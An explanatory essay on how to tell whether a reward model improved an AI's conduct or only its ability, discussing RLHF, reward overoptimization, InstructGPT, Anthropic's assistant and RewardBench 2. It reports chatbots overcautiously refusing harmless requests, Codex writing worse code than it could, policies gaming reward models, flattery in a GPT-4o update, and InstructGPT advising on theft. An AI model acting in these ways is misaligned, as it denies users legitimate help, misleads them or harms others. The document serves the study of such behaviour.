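# What evidence shows that a reward model improved alignment rather than capability

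## What has to be shown

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models late in training. A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever it receives in the style of the web pages it learned from, so developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. One such training run can take about a million answers, which is too many for people to grade. Instead, people grade a smaller number, a reward model learns to predict their grades, and the reward model scores the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

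RLHF came out of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, but it also makes models better at things that have little to do with alignment. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning from preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding. So when a paper proposes a better reward model and reports that the resulting policy scores higher, the higher score could come from a change in the policy's conduct, its ability, or both, and most of the usual tests cannot distinguish between these.

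### Training a reward model

The raw material is pairs. For each prompt there are two answers, and a person (or, increasingly, another model) marks one as better. For OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a project from 2020, about 80 contractors compared summaries of Reddit posts in this way. The standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also follow, turns the marks into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

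$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small on average over all the pairs:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

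A reward model's loss on a pair is about 0.05 if it scores the chosen answer three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores the chosen answer three points below.

Neither the formula nor the loss records why the judge preferred one answer. The chosen answer may have been correct where the other was wrong, frank where the other was evasive, or just longer, and the reward model receives the same label in each case.

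### Using it

The main use is to train the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this process finds answers that score well because the reward model is mistaken about them, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the objective as

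$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right) \right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are: here, how much likelier the policy finds its own answers than the starting model does, on a logarithmic scale and on average. In practice the score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty accrues word by word.

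Best-of-N sampling is simpler and needs no further training. The policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues use N = 16. The output stays close to that of the starting model, with a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The method can only return one of the N answers the policy wrote. If best-of-16 raises a mathematics score, the policy could already solve those problems some of the time, and the reward model was good at picking out the correct answers.

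### Reward overoptimization

Training too hard against a reward model can make its scores meaningless. OpenAI trained policies to write the summaries with weaker and weaker penalties, then asked people to judge the results. Past a certain point, the summaries got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to start gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

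Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. They called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and on these they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and watched both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

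$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ (a different quantity from the penalty above) controls how soon the decline starts. Bigger proxies and more data gave a better gold score. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. Lambert holds that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization for a given amount of drift, and Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on the training settings, so this is probably not settled.

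In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found much the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that with $M$ preference comparisons and a drift of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Drifting much further than $\log M$ adds no gain and risks the decline. Because of the logarithm, even ten times as much data extends the useful range only slightly.

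A policy's score under the reward that trained it is close to worthless as evidence, since it rises whether or not anything else does. Comparing reward models at a single stopping point may also measure one before its peak and another after. Overoptimization is a separate problem from distinguishing ability from conduct. The gold score is itself a preference score that combines everything judges like, so a fall in it could mean that the policy had become less competent or less honest.

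### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Many later writers start from this definition. He compares the AI to a human assistant. Teaching the assistant more about the world makes them better at the job but not more aligned, because alignment in this sense concerns motives.

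Nobody can read a motive off a test score, so experiments need something more concrete. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, has one of the more useful attempts. A model counts as capable of a task if prompting, or a small amount of extra training, can get it to do the task. It is misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, although it is capable of giving the preferred one and of telling which the user wants. The appendix then applies this to Codex. Before each programming problem the experimenters placed three solved examples, either correct or with a subtle bug. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even with an explicit instruction to write correct code, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Since the same model wrote better code after clean examples, lack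 of skill is a poor explanation. (The buggy prompts might have been so strange as to throw the model off. The paper thinks this unlikely, given how much bad code Codex had seen in training.)

For judging reward models, capability is what a model can do, and alignment concerns what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. This definition of alignment is weaker than Christiano's, because a model could behave well for reasons nobody would endorse. It is also too broad, because *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) measures propensities that include a preference for red over blue. Only tendencies such as lying, flattering, cheating and helping with harm matter here.

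Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also point out that a propensity can be too weak or too strong, whereas more capability never hurts on a test of capability. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a timid model would take the first and a reckless model the third. The arithmetic is easy enough that a wrong choice mostly reflects the model's attitude to risk.

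Helpfulness involves both alignment and capability. Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises their notion of helpfulness as making an effort to answer all non-harmful questions "concisely and efficiently". Making the effort is a matter of disposition, but answering efficiently, or at all, takes skill. Preference data can mix the two as well. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the "more helpful and honest" of two replies and mostly let them decide what the words meant. A worker might reject one reply because its code does not run and another because it lectures the user instead of fixing the code. A reward model trained on both judgements will push the policy towards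 better code and fewer lectures, and we cannot tell from a higher helpfulness score which of them improved.

### The usual evidence

In the easiest test, which needs no policy, researchers set aside some preference pairs and count how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. This measures how well the reward model predicts the labels. If the labels mostly track correctness, a good result mostly shows that the reward model can identify correct answers.

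The next kind of evidence comes from standard capability benchmarks, which test either a policy trained with the new reward or a set of answers picked by it. Malik and colleagues tested their best-of-16 selections on seven benchmarks, most of which cover mathematics, programming, general reasoning and factual recall. These are good tests of whether the answers improved, but they give a model very little opportunity to lie or flatter.

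Win rates and human ratings are closer to what users experience, because a human or machine judge compares whole answers or grades them on a scale. But they mix alignment with capability, as the preference data does, and they also reflect other things, such as length. People preferred one OpenAI model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, but 65% after a correction for length, so five points of that preference reflected length rather than skill at summarising or good conduct.

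Only propensity tests aim to measure conduct directly, by putting a model in a situation where it could lie, flatter or cheat and recording whether it does. They can also go wrong, as a small calculation shows.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a model is asked 100 factual questions and knows the answers to 60. When it knows an answer, it gives it 90% of the time and otherwise tells the user something they would rather hear. When it doesn't know, it says so and scores nothing. Its accuracy is therefore 54%. Two new reward models each train a copy of this model. Reward A increases the copy's knowledge without changing its honesty. Reward B adds no knowledge, but the copy stops misstating what it knows.

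| | Answers known | Known answers stated truthfully | Accuracy score | Known answers misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| After reward A | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
| After reward B | 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 |

A gained 18 points on the accuracy test and B gained 6, but only B changed the model's honesty. As the last column shows, A's model now tells more falsehoods than the starting model did, because it knows more things it can misstate.

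The score here is knowledge multiplied by honesty, so it can't show which of the two changed. Perfect honesty could add at most 6 points to the starting model's score, while perfect knowledge with the same dishonesty would add 36, so anyone choosing between rewards by accuracy will nearly always choose the one that improves knowledge. To see what B did, a researcher has to find out what the model believes by asking neutrally, then check whether it sticks to that when it has a reason not to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty in roughly this way. In the example, this gives honesty rates of 90% for the starting model, 90% for A and 100% for B.

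### Harmless because it cannot act

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with good conduct when it merely failed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied AI agents that operate a smartphone for a user. They collected 700 moments when the next tap matters, such as when a subscription page appears while the agent is trying to download a song. The agent can act safely (ask before paying), act unsafely (pay), or do nothing useful (for instance, tap an irrelevant part of the screen).

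AutoGLM 9B, a small agent, took the unsafe action in 9.5% of the cases the researchers could score and the safe action in 19.0%. It did nothing useful in the other 71.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action in 10.4% and the safe action in 62.0%. A ranking by harm alone would put AutoGLM slightly ahead, but among the cases where each agent acted on the decision, AutoGLM chose safely 67% of the time and Gemini 86%.

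Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from a subset of 200 cases. The agents' average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but their rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. A reward model that damages a policy's skills could produce a similar drop in unsafe actions, which would look like an improvement in safety.

Comparing an older model with a newer one can mislead in the same way. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents in working project folders, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm more often than the older DeepSeek-V3 (79.6% against 72.4%). But DeepSeek-V3.2 also failed to find a workable path about half as often, so some of the older model's apparent restraint was probably a lack of capability.

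### What a convincing experiment needs

The evidence has to come from two training runs that differ only in the reward. Both need the same starting model, prompts and amount of computation, and preferably the same drift penalty and a stopping rule fixed in advance, because the true score rises and falls during a run. Comparing the finished policy with the model it started from is not enough, because some of the change would have happened under the old reward too.

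The experiment also has to measure propensity separately from ability, though which method it uses is less important. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use questions so easy that ability hardly affects the answers. Tang and colleagues separate out the cases in which the agent failed to act, and a test of honesty can first establish what the model believes. The report should also include ordinary capability scores for both runs. If they fall, a drop in harmful behaviour may reflect a lack of ability, as with the phone agents. If they rise sharply, scores on any alignment test that rewards knowledge will rise too.

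An evaluation should count refusals separately. Suppose a third reward taught the model in the invented example to refuse half of all questions at random. Its misstatements would drop from 6 to 3, but it would be just as dishonest when it did answer. Lambert recalls chatbots from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way to close a program, saying that harming living beings is wrong. Those chatbots would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of dangerous requests, so a test should also include harmless requests that look dangerous.

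Finally, the tests should be unlike the training data. A reward model trained on pairs in which the honest answer opens with a caveat will produce a policy that opens with caveats, and that policy will score as honest on a test built from similar pairs. It would be more impressive if the same policy declined to fake a test result in a programming task, where caveats don't help it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's training data, held computation equal, and tested the model on tasks from other domains.

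## InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant, 2022

In January 2022 OpenAI made its RLHF-trained InstructGPT models the default on its API for developers. Anthropic described its own RLHF-trained assistant that April. Both companies asked people to compare answers, ran standard language benchmarks, and added a few tests of truthfulness, offensive language and bias. Later papers copied this set of tests, and most of its weaknesses were already visible in 2022.

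### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it further in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts from its customers. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used the same reward model for all three.

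In the main test, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in this final test. The result is still weaker evidence about values than those instructions suggest, because about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a model rarely has occasion to be untruthful or harmful. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports in a footnote that sexual, violent and abusive content was equally rare in both models' answers, so differences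 in such content can't explain much of the 85% win rate.

### What the reward model added

InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations as well as with a reward model, so its lead over GPT-3 doesn't show what the reward model contributed. Ouyang and colleagues also compared it with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the demonstrations alone, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. Overall, they ranked the models trained with the reward model highest, followed by the demonstration-only model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and plain GPT-3.

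So the last stage did add something, but this was not a controlled reward comparison. The reinforcement learning run used about twelve times as much computation as the demonstration-only run. The prompts differed too. Only 1,430 of the demonstration prompts came from customers and the contractors wrote the rest, whereas every prompt in the reinforcement learning stage came from customers, as did the prompts in the test. Some of the 73.4% may reflect practice on the right sort of request. (In the other direction, OpenAI chose among versions of the demonstration-only model by their reward-model scores, which probably made it a stronger opponent.)

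The two stages also had different effects on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common myths. An automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the demonstration-only model and 75% for the policy trained with the reward. But two of TruthfulQA's creators told OpenAI that the automatic scores overstated the gains, and Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement under human grading "small but significant". The reward stage probably produced most of the improvement, but the 75% figure is unreliable.

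Human raters found the demonstration-only model's continuations of rude sentences the least toxic of any model's. They also found them the least plausible and liked them least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or garbled. As with the phone agents that tapped at random, the model may have produced little toxic text because it wasn't doing the task.

### Why the small model won

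The preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model could mean that it had better values, that it followed instructions better, or only that its output looked more like an answer.

GPT-3 often didn't answer the request. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more writing exercises, as if the request came from a page of them. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model wrote the story. Almost any story would have been a better response than the exercises, and GPT-3's failure is weak evidence about whether it could have written one.

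OpenAI tested how much of the gap came from GPT-3 not treating prompts as instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the prompt that would get GPT-3 to do so. With the best text they found, the large InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead fell from 1.73 points to 0.90, so the better prompt alone closed about half the gap. The small InstructGPT still beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the better prompt, so prompting explained only part of its win.

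Greater ability is not the explanation. With examples to follow, the small InstructGPT scored 23.9 on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage, against 35.3 for the large GPT-3. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) has an even larger difference. On the task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 1.3-billion InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time and the 175-billion GPT-3 38.5%. (These were the versions on OpenAI's API, and OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models there by a slightly different method.)

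There is also little evidence of better values. Human graders rated the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Truthfulness improved only in the larger models, so it can't explain the smaller model's win.

The remaining improvement is in following instructions. OpenAI says the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. This counts as alignment under the definition in the Codex paper's appendix, because GPT-3 could do many of these tasks when prompted well but didn't do them when simply asked. But it is a narrow kind of alignment, because a model that reliably follows instructions will also carry out bad requests.

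### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Of OpenAI's other tests, the toxicity test is the most useful for checking whether InstructGPT had acquired values or had only learned to follow instructions. It gives the model the start of a sentence, often an unpleasant one, and software scores the continuation for toxicity. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. With no such instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3, averaging 0.40 against 0.29 at the largest size.

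If training had made the model averse to abuse, some of that aversion should have appeared even without the instruction to be respectful. Better instruction following predicts all three results. If OpenAI had tested the model only with that instruction, its values would have appeared to improve.

When asked for advice on stealing from a grocery store, GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave advice, such as switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3 was safer only because it didn't answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps the InstructGPT models' greatest limitation.

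The result on invented facts is harder to interpret. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT added other information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT may have been more truthful. It may also have been better at identifying the task as a summary, while GPT-3 sometimes continued the article and so added new details. Comparing the models only on responses that clearly attempted the task would have helped to separate these explanations.

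TruthfulQA has a different problem, which is that a model can raise its score for truth by declining to answer. In one variant of the test, OpenAI told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The automatic grader then rated 93% of answers from the 6-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward as true, but only 19% as both true and informative. Without that instruction, the figures were 59% and 57%. Judged on truth alone, the policy would have seemed to gain a lot in honesty, when it had become more cautious because OpenAI asked it to.

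Training didn't reduce bias. OpenAI used pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a pronoun, and measured how evenly the model split its probability between them. A score of 1 means no preference. On one of the two sets, when prompted to be respectful, the large GPT-3 scored 0.36 and InstructGPT scored 0.24, so InstructGPT was more lopsided. Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT seemed more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype. The measure may therefore reflect confidence as much as prejudice.

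### The alignment tax

The contractors' ratings rose, but scores on several standard benchmarks fell. When alignment training reduces a model's capability, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. OpenAI worried that people would use unaligned models if aligned ones were worse at tasks they care about.

OpenAI addressed this by continuing to train the policy on some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. It used eight of these pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. The final InstructGPT models were trained this way. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them.

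| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reward model, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

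The pretraining text recovered most of the losses. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't work nearly as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty a hundred times the usual size didn't restore the scores, and it lowered the reward.

Not all of the alignment tax was lost ability. Without examples, the demonstration-only model scored little more than half of what GPT-3 did on DROP, but with a few examples in the prompt it scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so it could still do the task. DROP grades an answer by how many words it shares with the expected one, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences loses marks for style. Even with examples, the policy trained with the reward and no pretraining text scored well below GPT-3 on DROP and 13 points below it on translation, so it probably lost some skill, or at least became much harder to prompt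 into using it.

The remedy, adding pretraining text, raised the SQuADv2 score by 16 points without examples in the prompt and 18 points with them, but barely changed the contractors' preferences. The contractors must therefore have been judging something other than reading comprehension. Preference and capability scores tend to rise together across many models, and few later papers have separated them in this way.

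### Anthropic's two kinds of preference

OpenAI had combined every consideration in one ranking. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply, which Anthropic then treated as the worse one in training. The first batch had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

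Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, as did one trained only on harmlessness at picking the more helpful reply.

Lack of skill can't explain accuracy well below chance. A reward model that couldn't tell which reply was more harmful would be right about half the time. To do much worse, it has to distinguish the replies and consistently give the higher score to the one the crowdworkers marked as worse. This is easy to understand for a request to plan a robbery, since the more helpful reply contains the better plan. Of the results in the two papers, this one most clearly concerns what a reward model rewards, although it doesn't cover the policies trained with those models.

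More capable reward models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight, the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, lost 7.4% in accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion, lost 1.5%. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

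### The helpful-only comparison

Anthropic also trained one policy with a reward model built on helpfulness data alone, and another with a reward model built on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers chatted with two models side by side and chose a reply at each turn. In one test they judged helpfulness, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies. The helpfulness-only policy was rated more helpful, but it was far easier to provoke into harm. The policy trained with both kinds of data was much less harmful and still very helpful.

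This is an early comparison of rewards based on different values. Both policies had the same type of starting model and the same training method, and the main difference was which preferences went into the reward. If one policy had been more capable overall, it should have had an advantage both at being helpful and at recognising a trick, but each policy did better in only one of the tests. The combined policy was also rated well for helpfulness, so it probably wasn't harmless just because it couldn't do anything.

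Anthropic's comparison of the combined and helpful-only policies still falls short of a controlled comparison of rewards. The combined reward model was trained on extra data. Anthropic also took practice prompts from the same comparisons that trained the reward model, so the combined policy probably practised on hostile prompts that the helpful-only policy never saw. The test for harm used the same kind of attack, by the same pool of workers, as the training data, so it can't show whether the policy would behave better in other settings. The usual helpfulness ranking also reversed on prompts written by professional writers. Crowdworkers preferred the combined policy's answers to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpful-only policy. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the prompts, many of which they thought were easy.

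Refusals are a further complication because a reply such as "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on a harmful request and is easier to learn than being useful. Some of Anthropic's earlier models were overcautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. Workers always continued the conversation with the worse reply, so the data had few examples of an excellent response to a bad request, such as explaining the harm and talking the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

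The paper has one better-controlled experiment. Anthropic trained two policies with identical settings on equal amounts of data, but one reward model learned from the original comparisons and the other from a mixture that included replies by newer, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But both runs used only helpfulness data, and the only measure was preference, so the gain could have been in skill, conduct or style. In 2022, nobody at Anthropic used this experiment's controls together with the better tests from the helpful-only comparison. *Constitutional AI*, the company's follow-up that December, again trained helpful-only and combined helpful-and-harmless policies for comparison, and it repeats the finding that the combined kind is significantly more harmless.

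### When the tax became a bonus

Anthropic's benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. RLHF lowered the scores of Anthropic's small models, and Bai and colleagues put the cutoff for this loss at around 10 billion parameters. When prompts included no worked examples, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF on nearly every test except trivia. With worked examples, their scores stayed about the same. Bai and colleagues call the gains "alignment bonuses".

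Gains that vanish when the prompt includes examples probably don't reflect new knowledge. More likely, the trained models needed less help to recognize the task, much as InstructGPT did. Model size alone can't explain the alignment tax, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter policy lost ground on HellaSwag before pretraining data was mixed into its training, while Anthropic's smaller 52-billion-parameter policy gained on it. The two companies' methods differed in too many ways to say why. Results from Anthropic's small models are also harder to interpret because nearly all the feedback was on replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have suited the large policies better.

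Programming was a cleaner test because the feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues gave models already trained on Python the ordinary RLHF training for conversation, and the large ones got better at writing short programs. But the original Python model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt described a helpful assistant and included a couple of coding examples.

They also repeated the Codex paper's experiment with buggy code in the prompt. The RLHF models did no better than the models they were trained from, even after a search for the most favourable settings. This is a single result on one kind of task, but it separates capability from alignment well, because RLHF had improved performance on an ordinary coding benchmark but not on a test of whether a model writes the best code it can.

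Bai and colleagues write that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". This is partly true, since the large reward models were much better at learning both kinds of preference. But the same capability can serve opposite goals. They mention a 2019 accident in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The model stayed fluent and could still learn from the reward, but it learned to produce negative sentiment.

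Honesty improved on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but the reward was a flawed measure of honesty. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often chose replies with web addresses that didn't work. On a separate set of test pairs, the reward model picked the better reply 86% of the time, compared with a human average of 75%. It made three confident mistakes, all about honesty. In the worst, on a question about how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation with wrong numbers to an admission of not knowing. Training a policy on such a reward encourages it to sound informed. Rewarding approval can encourage flattery in the same way, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

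### Whose preferences these were

When a win rate does reflect values, it reflects the raters' values. OpenAI selected its small group of contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about nine in ten had a degree. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one rater. They also had to guess what the customer wanted. The customers were an unusual group too, since the first people on the waiting list for OpenAI's API were its own employees.

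Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the results depended on these particular contractors. A second group, which had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training set. This is decent evidence that the models had not learned the quirks of a few individuals. It is weaker evidence that the wider public would share these preferences, because the second group came from the same agencies.

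Anthropic relied on even fewer people. At one stage about 20 workers, all in the United States, had produced roughly 80% of the data. None of the 28 core workers who answered its survey was over 54. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement was probably noise rather than a difference in values, because the largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did.

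OpenAI asked its contractors to reward humility about what a model doesn't know. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led contractors to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference.

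## RewardBench 2 and other reward-model benchmarks

Training a policy to test a reward model is slow and expensive, so developers prefer to test the reward model first on a fixed set of answers whose quality they already know. Such a benchmark is useful if its scores predict how good the trained policies will be, and since 2024 several groups have checked whether they do. Some measured policy quality by an average over standard tests, some by public votes, and some by the score of another reward model. All of these measures can rise without any change in the policy's conduct.

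RewardBench (2024), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, describe as the first benchmark of this kind, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Malik and colleagues released a harder successor, RewardBench 2, in 2025, and the leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it. (A later version of their paper has the title *RewardEval*.)

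### One right answer in four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and gets credit only if the one right answer scores highest. Guessing would earn 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench.

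| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
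| Ties | 102 | Any of several, such as any colour of the rainbow | Incorrect |

In the Ties domain, the reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. Part of the domain score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

Safety is the only RewardBench 2 domain mainly about conduct. Factuality tests knowledge more than honesty, because a reward model passes it by detecting errors. Even on Safety, a reward model that always scored refusals above compliant answers would do very well, because, as Malik and colleagues describe it, each prompt comes with one answer that declines, at least in part, and three that comply.

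Safety has little influence on the ranking of the leading models either. Among the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' table of top performers, Safety scores range from 88.1 to 96.9, while scores for precise instruction following range from 35.0 to 66.3. The top model probably ranks first because of its scores in the harder domains, which mostly test skill.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

Malik and colleagues first checked their benchmark against best-of-N sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt, and the researchers graded the selected answers.

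Of the seven tests, GSM8K and MATH measure mathematics, HumanEval+ measures programming, BIG-Bench Hard measures general reasoning, and PopQA measures factual recall. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, and AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate decided by an LLM judge. Across the 113 reward models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

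This result is strong but not surprising. The benchmark and the outcome both require the reward model to find a correct answer among several, so the outcome nearly repeats the benchmark with different prompts. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the outcome best, and Math scores predicted the mathematics and programming tests especially well. None of the seven tests measured safety, so the study doesn't show whether a reward model with a high Safety score picks safer answers.

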